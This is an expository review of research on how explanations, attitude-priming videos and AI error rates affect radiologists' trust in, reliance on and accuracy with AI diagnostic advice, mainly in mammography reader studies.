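# Explanations and attitude priming in AI-assisted radiology: what changes radiologists' trust and accuracy

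## What is measured when a study asks about a radiologist's trust in AI?

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and computed tomography (CT) scans, which show the body in thin slices. Artificial intelligence (AI) in this field mostly means software that analyzes such an image and returns a finding, a score or a category. The radiologist compares this output, the AI advice, with the image and remains responsible for the report.

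Radiologists often follow AI software when it is wrong. Researchers have tested two common remedies. One is to accompany the AI's advice with an explanation that indicates why the AI gave it. The other is to try to change the radiologist's attitude to AI before the first image appears. The results do not agree well, partly because "trust in AI" can mean two different things: a score on a questionnaire, or what a radiologist does with a doubtful mammogram.

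### A reading with AI

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists each read 15 mammogram examinations online. Each examination showed two views of both breasts, and the radiologists gave each breast a score. A button displayed the AI advice. Depending on their group, participants could also lay a heatmap over the image (red for a high probability of malignant tissue, green for none expected) and open a bar chart of case attributes, such as the margin of a mass or the patient's age. Once they submitted their scores, they could not go back. The researchers had chosen the advice themselves, and a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and rated the attributes, but the researchers told all participants that a real AI was helping them.

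The scores came from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging reports. Category 1 means a negative examination, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one, and 5 a finding highly suggestive of cancer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues left out the remaining two categories, 0, which marks an assessment as incomplete, and 6, which requires a prior biopsy. With five categories, advice can be wrong by one step or two, and a reader who rejects wrong advice can still choose another wrong score.

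AI advice can reach radiologists before they look at any images, for instance as a flag on a worklist. In a concurrent reading, the image and advice appear together. In a sequential reading, the radiologist commits to an answer before seeing the advice and may then revise it, so the AI acts as a second reader. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) used sequential reading. Twenty radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres examined CT scans for lung nodules (small spots that may or may not be cancer), estimated the chance of malignancy and advised on follow-up before they saw the AI's findings.

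### What may come with the advice

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, colour the image regions that supposedly influenced the AI's output most; software normally computes them from the model's internal workings. A box or an arrow marks the suspicious spot. An example-based explanation shows a similar image with a known diagnosis alongside the case. A feature list names properties such as the diameter or margin of a nodule, sometimes with a weight for each. Counterfactual explanations show what would have to differ for the output to change, and rule-based ones give an if-then rule. A text explanation gives reasons in sentences.

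These explanations are usually local, meaning that each concerns one output from one image. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, of which 69 used only local explanations, four used only global ones and nine used both. Feature importance, which includes heatmaps and weighted lists, appeared in 58 of the studies, examples in 14 and counterfactuals in eight.

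An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. Many explanations in reader studies cannot be faithful because people made them. The heatmaps in the mammography experiment did not come from a model. In the CT study the AI was real, but two expert radiologists provided the nodule characteristics that served as its explanation. Such experiments can show how readers react to a plausible-looking explanation, but not whether a real model would produce one.

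In attitudinal priming, readers get a favourable, unfavourable or mixed message about AI before they start, and the researcher looks for a shift in how they treat its advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used edited videos of authorities in medical AI talking about its potential, its pitfalls, or both. The mixed version is meant to create some doubt, so that readers check the advice, and some goodwill, so that they don't dismiss it.

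### Trust and reliance

Trust here is an attitude, meaning how far radiologists say they believe in the AI and are willing to act on its advice. Researchers mostly measure it with rating scales. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning whether the radiologist's final decision follows the advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own reading or contrary evidence, is one cause of over-reliance.

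Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Trust concerns the system as a whole and builds up over time, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on its advice. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A radiologist who distrusts the software may still accept its score at the end of a long worklist, and one who trusts it may reject its score for a particular image.

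Stated trust and behaviour are only loosely linked. Outside radiology, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they took its recommendation, so stated reliance accounts for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Among the Dutch radiologists, stated trust fell in the group that saw explanations, but Ewals and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many assessments the readers changed.

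Stated trust can rise while accuracy stays the same. An explanation may reassure readers who would have given the same answer anyway. It may also make readers follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, so that they gain on right advice and lose on wrong advice. Trust ratings also partly reflect whether the reader agrees with the AI. In the 2024 study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, which tested clinicians on melanoma rather than radiology, trust rose by 17.5% when explanations were added to the AI's advice. But clinicians' average rating was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they disagreed. With explanations, their ratings were nearly the same for predictions the AI made with high confidence (6.95) and low confidence (6.96). Because ratings rise with agreement, they are a poor guide to cases where either the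 reader or the AI needs correcting.

Ideally, readers would show appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust calibration should help them do this. Ewals and colleagues describe it as aligning a person's trust in the AI with what the AI can actually do, so it concerns attitude, while appropriate reliance concerns behaviour. Trust calibration is easily confused with probability calibration, which does not involve the reader. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the nodules to which it assigns a 30% chance of cancer turn out to be cancer. Ewals and colleagues use the word in both senses, since they also "calibrated" their model's output, meaning that they rescaled it to a different share of malignant cases.

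Their figures show how a radiologist's trust can be miscalibrated even when the model's probabilities are calibrated. When the AI marked a nodule as malignant with high confidence, the probability of malignancy was 38%. Even if that number is accurate, a radiologist who takes "high confidence" to mean "almost certainly cancer" trusts the AI beyond its capabilities and is likely to over-rely on it.

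### From reliance to accuracy

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. Let *C* be the share of correct answers that readers give when the advice is right, and *W* the share they give when it is wrong. Then

accuracy = *aC* + (1 − *a*)*W*

Schoeffer and colleagues derive an equivalent sum for yes-or-no decisions, in which correct answers come from following right advice and overriding wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a reader who always follows it scores 70%, and one who always overrides it scores 30%. The score of a reader who follows some advice and overrides the rest depends on how well they can tell right advice from wrong.

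The formula fits the mammography data. Of the 30 pieces of advice (one per breast), 22 were right, so *a* is 73%. Readers who opened the advice were correct 78% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. The formula therefore gives 65%, which matches the accuracy Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report for decisions where the reader consulted the AI. Accuracy over all decisions was 64%. Schoeffer and colleagues call it complementarity when human involvement improves on the AI alone, but here accuracy was lower than the 73% the AI would have scored alone.

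An explanation or a priming video changes *C* by Δ*C* and *W* by Δ*W*. It improves accuracy only if *a*·Δ*C* + (1 − *a*)·Δ*W* is positive. An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on *a*.

| | *C* | *W* | Accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% | 40% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Readers become warier | 85% | 60% | 77.5% | 83.75% |
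| Readers become more trusting | 100% | 25% | 77.5% | 96.25% |

The warier readers now get 20 percentage points more of the wrong-advice cases right and 5 points fewer of the others. This raises their overall accuracy with the weaker AI but lowers it by 3.75 points with the stronger one, which gives so little wrong advice. The gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right 80% of the time. Experimenters often plant far more errors than a good product would make, since they need enough of them to study (27% of the advice in the mammography experiment was wrong). An intervention can therefore look useful in the laboratory and do harm in a clinic, even if readers behave identically in both.

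In the 70% column, both interventions raise accuracy to 77.5%, so a study that reported only this total would make them look equally good. But one made readers better at catching the AI's errors, and the other made them much worse. If radiologists are kept in the loop to catch errors, that difference is the main result. Studies should therefore report *C* and *W* separately, which also lets a hospital use its own value of *a*.

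This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from the general literature on AI advice. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment found no sign that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) provides a general method for measuring two losses separately, the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell right advice from wrong.

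The formula counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, though radiologists do not consider them equally serious. A reader's *C* and *W* can also change with the system's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people came to over-rely on accurate systems and under-rely on weak ones. Replacing 70% with 95% in the formula therefore gives only a first estimate of what would happen in a clinic.

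### The first answer and the last

A reader who answers correctly after seeing correct advice may have already known the answer or may have needed the advice. *C* and *W* cannot distinguish these cases, but a sequential reading can because it records an answer before the advice appears.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which they define as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The older scoring method ignores the first answer. A newer one, from 2023, counts only the four combinations in which the advice could have changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

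| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older label | Newer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

This gives two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the reader switched to the right answer, out of those where the reader began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the reader kept the right answer, out of those where the reader began right and the advice was wrong. Suppose a radiologist starts out wrong and gets right advice in 20 cases, and switches in 12 of them. In another 10 cases the radiologist starts out right and gets wrong advice, and keeps the original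 answer in seven. Relative AI reliance is then 60% and relative self-reliance is 70%, while a perfect reader would score 100% on both.

The older scheme counts a reader who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong as over-reliant, although the advice may have changed nothing. The newer scoring removes this problem, but its ratios use only a small part of the data, so they tend to be imprecise. The two ratios also have to be reported separately, for the same reason as *C* and *W*. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based ones, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. An average of the two ratios would have hidden that examples made people more persuadable.

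### Three features of a design that can settle the question

Researchers can measure the effect of AI advice by including an unaided arm, in which readers see the images without AI. Suppose readers get 28% of cases right when the advice is wrong. The advice greatly reduced their accuracy if they would have got 60% right alone, but did not reduce it if they would have got 28% right anyway. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did not include an unaided arm. Their readers left the advice unopened in 16% of the examinations and were correct in 61% of the decisions they made without it, but they chose those cases themselves, so the 61% cannot serve as a control.

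The sequential order gets an unaided answer from every reader, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used it. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions involve no independent first answer. A sequential experiment may therefore understate how much advice sways a radiologist who sees it from the start.

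To measure what an explanation adds, a study needs an arm with advice but no explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites, among its positive results, a rise in the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmap-like explanations. Because the assistance combined advice with explanations, the advice alone might account for the whole rise. The 2023 experiment *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* separated the two by giving each physician advice on eight chest X-rays, with arrows on the image as the explanation for four chosen at random.

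The third feature, rotating right and wrong advice across the same cases, is the easiest to overlook. In the mammography experiment, every participant saw the same wrong advice on the same breasts, so the 50-point gap between *C* and *W* reflects both the effect of the advice and the difficulty of those images. The readers' errors mostly ran in the same direction as the AI's, which suggests the advice was a large part of the cause, but its share cannot be measured with this design. If half of the readers had received right advice on a given mammogram and the other half wrong advice, with the groups swapped on the next one, each image would have served as its own control.

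### Opinion and behaviour in the published studies

Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 30 measured trust (the paper gives 31 in one place), 20 of them with closed questions such as rating scales. Twenty-three measured task performance by checking it against the true answer. Only two measured "reliance", which the review defines as willingness to hand control to the machine. It puts changes of decision under "explanation power" instead. Six studies measured how far users changed their predictions after seeing the explanation, and four more looked at agreement with the system or at changed perceptions of its output. So about ten of the 82 came close to recording whether people moved towards the advice.

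Studies measure accuracy as well as trust. In medical imaging alone, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured an effect on decisions, 23 of them with positive results, and 33 assessments of trust, 24 of which found a rise. Most studies don't measure the step between trust and accuracy, which is whether readers followed the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

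In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten nuclear medicine radiologists in the UK rated three kinds of explanation for an AI that stages lung cancer. Every kind raised their stated willingness to adopt the AI. Such ratings can help a hospital judge whether its staff will accept a product, but they don't measure whether staff would stage cancers more accurately with it.

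Trust scores are also hard to compare. Most teams in the 82 studies wrote their own questionnaires, and hardly any reused a question from earlier work. The 2024 review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* includes imaging studies that measured trust in different ways. One surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about whether explanations raised their trust. Another, an experiment with 13 radiologists, used confidence in a label as a proxy for trust.

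The 82 studies exclude experiments with a simulated AI because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues wanted explanations that a real system had produced. They removed 19 such experiments at the last stage of screening. Simulating the AI is the easiest way to decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so the exclusion probably removed some of the better tests of over-reliance. Researchers have developed the finer measures of reliance mostly with people who have no medical training. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers.

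## How far does AI advice sway radiologists when nothing is done to counter it?

We can judge whether an explanation or a priming message helps only if we know how radiologists respond to AI advice without any intervention. The best-known figures, from mammography, are worrying.

### Wrong categories on a mammogram

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

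| Readers | Number | Mean experience with mammography | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, inexperienced readers scored almost as well as those with a decade of practice, but when it was wrong, they scored 26 percentage points lower than that group. If these percentages hold for the 40 test cases, where the AI was right 70% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. A reader who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70%.

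Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports as a limitation that nobody read the mammograms without AI, which was also true of the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. The figures therefore don't show how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy.

The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that leads to unnecessary follow-up rather than missed cancers. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of 10 and their own assessments a two. The AI was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms, but people who rate it that far above themselves will understandably defer to it.

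The opening run of ten correct suggestions may have encouraged this belief. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the run as a way to establish the system's credibility. Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust an AI might "stop critically engaging" with its results, as quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Reading times fell over the course of the experiment, which could equally reflect this problem or growing familiarity with the interface. To measure the run's effect, the researchers would have needed a second group that saw some incorrect suggestions in its first ten cases. Such a run is realistic, though, because a good product is right most of the time, so radiologists in a clinic will see much longer runs.

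The experiment also gave readers more than the AI's advice. Pictures of the interface in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, show a heatmap that readers could turn off. The heatmap may therefore account for some of the readers' willingness to follow wrong advice. Still, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a similar gap between right and wrong advice, so the overall pattern is not unique to this experiment.

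### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did collect unaided readings. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They read first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit, a commercial AI that scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. In this study, Lunit marked every region that scored at least 10. The researchers chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms, but had correctly marked 26 cancers and cleared six normal mammograms.

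For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. The same readers saw the same images both times, so differences between cases cannot explain the drop.

On the false alarms, median specificity (the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears) rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, although one would expect automation bias to make readers recall more healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The marks draw attention to those regions, but the low scores may have reassured readers by indicating that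 the AI had rated them as not very suspicious.

Both changes could thus have occurred because readers recalled fewer women in the second round. The AI could have caused that drop by leaving cases unmarked and giving low scores. Seeing the cases a second time could also have contributed, because every reader did the unaided round first. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown whether it did.

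The eye tracking partly supports the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attribute the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses", and they found no change in visual search when the AI was right. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations looks too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. Some of them may well have looked at the lesion and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. The exact size of the loss is also uncertain, because the study covered only 14 missed cancers, ten readers and one product.

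Experienced readers may be better at resisting an AI's false alarms than at noticing what it missed. The results of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* fit this explanation. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery of the brain) on 20 scans, with and without AI. The AI's false alarms reduced the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Together with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, these figures suggest that experience protects readers against false alarms, although it did not protect the experienced UK readers when the AI missed findings.

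### A pull towards the AI's own balance of errors

A radiologist can find more cancers by recalling more women, or spare more healthy women by recalling fewer, without getting better at telling who has cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, show that both the setting and the AI shift this balance. They used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the reading, with two reading each examination and a consensus discussion following if either flagged it. They read the examinations first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software, set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

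| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

AI played no part in the jump from the first row to the second. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually sensed how many cancers were in the set of cases and, without quite intending to, began to flag more. The AI's advice then moved their flagging rate part of the way back to the AI's own setting. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124.

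When radiologists changed their calls, they almost always went from positive to negative. They did so 66 times in one reading position and 102 times in the other, and changed from negative to positive only two and four times. Most of the women whose results they changed to negative were healthy, but 25 of the 66 and 32 of the 102 had cancer. Radiologists changed their minds most often about doubtful cases, reversing 30% and 48% of their positive calls on examinations in BI-RADS category 3 ("probably benign"). They rarely reversed a positive call when they had seen three or more signs of malignancy.

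Part of this effect may not carry over to a clinic. Readers in ordinary screening already have a specificity close to the AI's, so the AI has less room to change it. The same may be true of the effect in Taib and colleagues' study, where the test set also had a high proportion of cancers and readers also moved towards fewer recalls.

### When a narrower search helps

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also tracked radiologists' eyes but reached a much more positive conclusion. Twelve screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the AI, the area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from healthy cases across all thresholds (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect),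 rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant.

With the AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says low scores probably reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second look.

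This could easily be the same behaviour that Taib and colleagues recorded. A reader who concentrates on the region the AI marks and skims the rest has more time for the lesion when the mark is right, but can miss a cancer in the part they skim. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors and reported them separately, whereas the averages in Gommers's study combine cases with right and wrong advice. Readers in that study could therefore have improved on average while doing worse on the few cancers that the AI missed. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers's team noted that using AI to guide where readers look may raise concerns about automation bias.

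### Radiologists who move too little

The largest experiment seemed to find the opposite fault. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists gave a probability for each of many possible findings on a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither along with the X-ray. No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

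The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnostic quality on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did shift their probability estimates towards the AI's. Diagnostic quality improved when the AI was highly confident and fell when it was uncertain. AI assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed those who were confident.

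Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability, and found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This second mistake is needed to explain why assistance sometimes did harm, because a reader who only gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it.

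As an example with invented numbers, suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist notices a shadow and raises the probability to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. The AI's estimate is also 70%, based entirely on the same shadow, so it adds no new evidence and the right answer is still 70%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and gets 84%. One who makes the same mistake but gives the AI's estimate only half its weight multiplies 7/3 by the square root of 7/3 and gets 78%, which is still too high even though this radiologist underweights the AI.

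*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares the same data with an experiment of its own, also reports automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is better to give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI.

AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, which the average doesn't show. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases. When he converted each probability into a yes or a no, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. He then examined which radiologists had gained, using two traits measured without AI. These were accuracy and how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time scores perfectly on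 the second trait.

Radiologists gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI for each standard deviation of higher accuracy, and 0.49 points more for each standard deviation by which their confidence better matched their accuracy, holding the other factor constant. Adding up these coefficients gives a gain of about 1.7 points for a less accurate radiologist who judges their own reliability well, and a loss of about 0.7 points for a more accurate one who judges it poorly. These effects are small, are only associations, and lose statistical significance in a subsample of 140 radiologists. The pattern makes sense, though, because less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct, and correcting them depends on knowing when to defer to the AI.

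### How both errors can occur together

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, treats automation bias and algorithmic aversion (the rejection of information because an algorithm supplied it) as opposite effects. They are opposite on a single decision, but the same person can show both in one morning. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is often cited as evidence of over-reliance, but it also shows under-reliance, since even the most experienced readers chose a different category in nearly a fifth of the cases where the AI was right.

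The two research traditions also measure errors differently. Over-reliance is judged case by case, whereas automation neglect compares how far readers move towards the AI's answer on average with how far they should have moved. If the AI is better than most of its users, they should usually move a long way. A radiologist who always moves halfway towards the AI will move too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more, or less, fixes one error and worsens the other.

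The form of the advice may also matter, because a reader can adopt a BI-RADS category as it stands but has to combine a page of probabilities into a conclusion. None of these experiments compared the two directly, so this is a guess.

In practice, radiologists vary in how much they rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a US hospital system through more than 100,000 scans as an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) came into use. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positives, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at the start to 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Agreement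 rates can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also found no change in patient mortality, but that measure is too coarse to settle the question.

### Error rates in the laboratory and in the clinic

The mammography experiments contained far more wrong advice than a screening radiologist would normally see. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the commercial AI alone missed 118 of 379 cancers and flagged 15 of 379 healthy women. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening. In MASAI, a randomized trial of AI in Swedish breast screening that Sánchez reviews, about eight women per 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next round. The last row of this table applies the AI's two error rates to that population.

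| Setting | Share of AI advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 40 test cases | 30% |
| Taib and colleagues, 60 cases | 47% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI alone, half of the women with cancer | 18% |
| The same AI with eight cancers per 1,000 women | about 4% |

The mix of errors would also change, with false alarms making up nearly all of the 4%. The AI would miss a cancer in roughly one examination in 400, compared with about one in four in the test set of Taib and colleagues. If readers in a clinic lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, as the UK readers did, they would miss about 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women. That would be a serious harm, though better detection elsewhere could outweigh it. This estimate combines figures from three studies, so it is only an order of magnitude.

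The MASAI trial suggests that the gains can be larger. Among nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more frequent (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), and specificity was the same in both groups. The trial compared entire screening procedures, so it doesn't show how often radiologists missed a cancer because the AI hadn't flagged it. Sánchez concludes that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues proves that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't measure how large the effect is in routine work.

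AI errors are rarer in a clinic than in the laboratory, but each one does not necessarily sway radiologists less. Laboratory readers know that carelessness won't harm a patient, which may make them defer more. But they also see the AI fail often enough to grow suspicious, whereas a radiologist who has watched it succeed for months may not. Breast radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the UK study quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. None of the mammography experiments varied only the AI's error rate, so they cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

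## What happened when one experiment tested both explanations and attitude priming?

The mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations and attitude priming on the same images. Neither made a significant difference to readers' errors. The researchers also recorded what readers opened, in what order and for how long, and this behaviour partly explains the result.

### Fifteen mammograms and seven groups

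Three experienced radiologists chose 15 mammograms to represent common clinical cases, and all 92 participants read them in the same order. On seven mammograms, the AI advice was right for both breasts. On the other eight, it was wrong for only one breast. The AI's rating was too high in four of these eight cases and too low in the other four. Six of the wrong ratings were off by one BI-RADS category, and the other two were off by two. The researchers kept large errors rare so that participants would keep believing the advice.

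The correct category was based on the original clinical report, which reflected two readings, and a third reading by an independent radiologist. An answer counted as correct if it matched the experts' category, whether or not the patient turned out to have cancer.

The researchers ran the experiment as two studies and assigned readers to the groups at random.

| Group | Heatmap | Case attributes | Video before the first case |
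|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no explanation | No | No | None |
| Study 1: heatmap only | Yes | No | None |
| Study 1: full explanation | Yes | Yes | None |
| Study 2: no video | Yes | Yes | None |
| Study 2: positive | Yes | Yes | What AI can do in diagnosis |
| Study 2: negative | Yes | Yes | Its pitfalls and limits |
| Study 2: mixed | Yes | Yes | Both |

The case attributes were a bar chart of six properties: the shape, margin and density of a mass, the uniformity of the image, and the patient's age and genetic predisposition. A senior radiologist rated each property from −3 (suggests benign) to 3 (suggests malignant), and the bars supposedly showed how much each had influenced the AI. Readers had to hold the mouse over a field to see the chart, which closed after 10 seconds so nobody could leave it open without looking at it.

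In theory, such explanations let a reader trace the advice back to the image and check it. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues expected that they might backfire. A busy reader may pick out whatever supports a decision already made, and a sophisticated-looking display may persuade readers that the AI is sound without their checking it. A heatmap over the wrong region can also draw attention away from the right one.

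About two thirds of the participants came from Iran and the rest from Europe. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used AI or its predecessor, computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on an image.

### The results by group

Across all 2,760 decisions, one for each breast, readers were less accurate than the AI alone (64% versus 73%). After opening the AI's advice, they were correct 78% of the time when the advice was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

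Errors did not differ significantly among the three explanation groups or among the four priming groups. Experience with mammography made no significant difference either, although Dratsch and colleagues had found that very experienced readers were better at resisting wrong advice. All groups took about the same time, on average 79 seconds per mammogram.

Readers scored too low 73% of the time when the AI's advice was too low, and too high 58% of the time when the advice was too high. Their average errors were largest on the two breasts where the AI was off by two categories.

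The article gives two different counts of the AI's wrong suggestions. The design has eight, but the results mention a match between human and AI errors "in 6 out of 7 cases". Eight must be right, because it fits the 27% error rate and the four errors in each direction. The article names only one exception to the match, the left breast on mammogram 10, so the sentence should probably read seven out of eight.

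### What the readers opened

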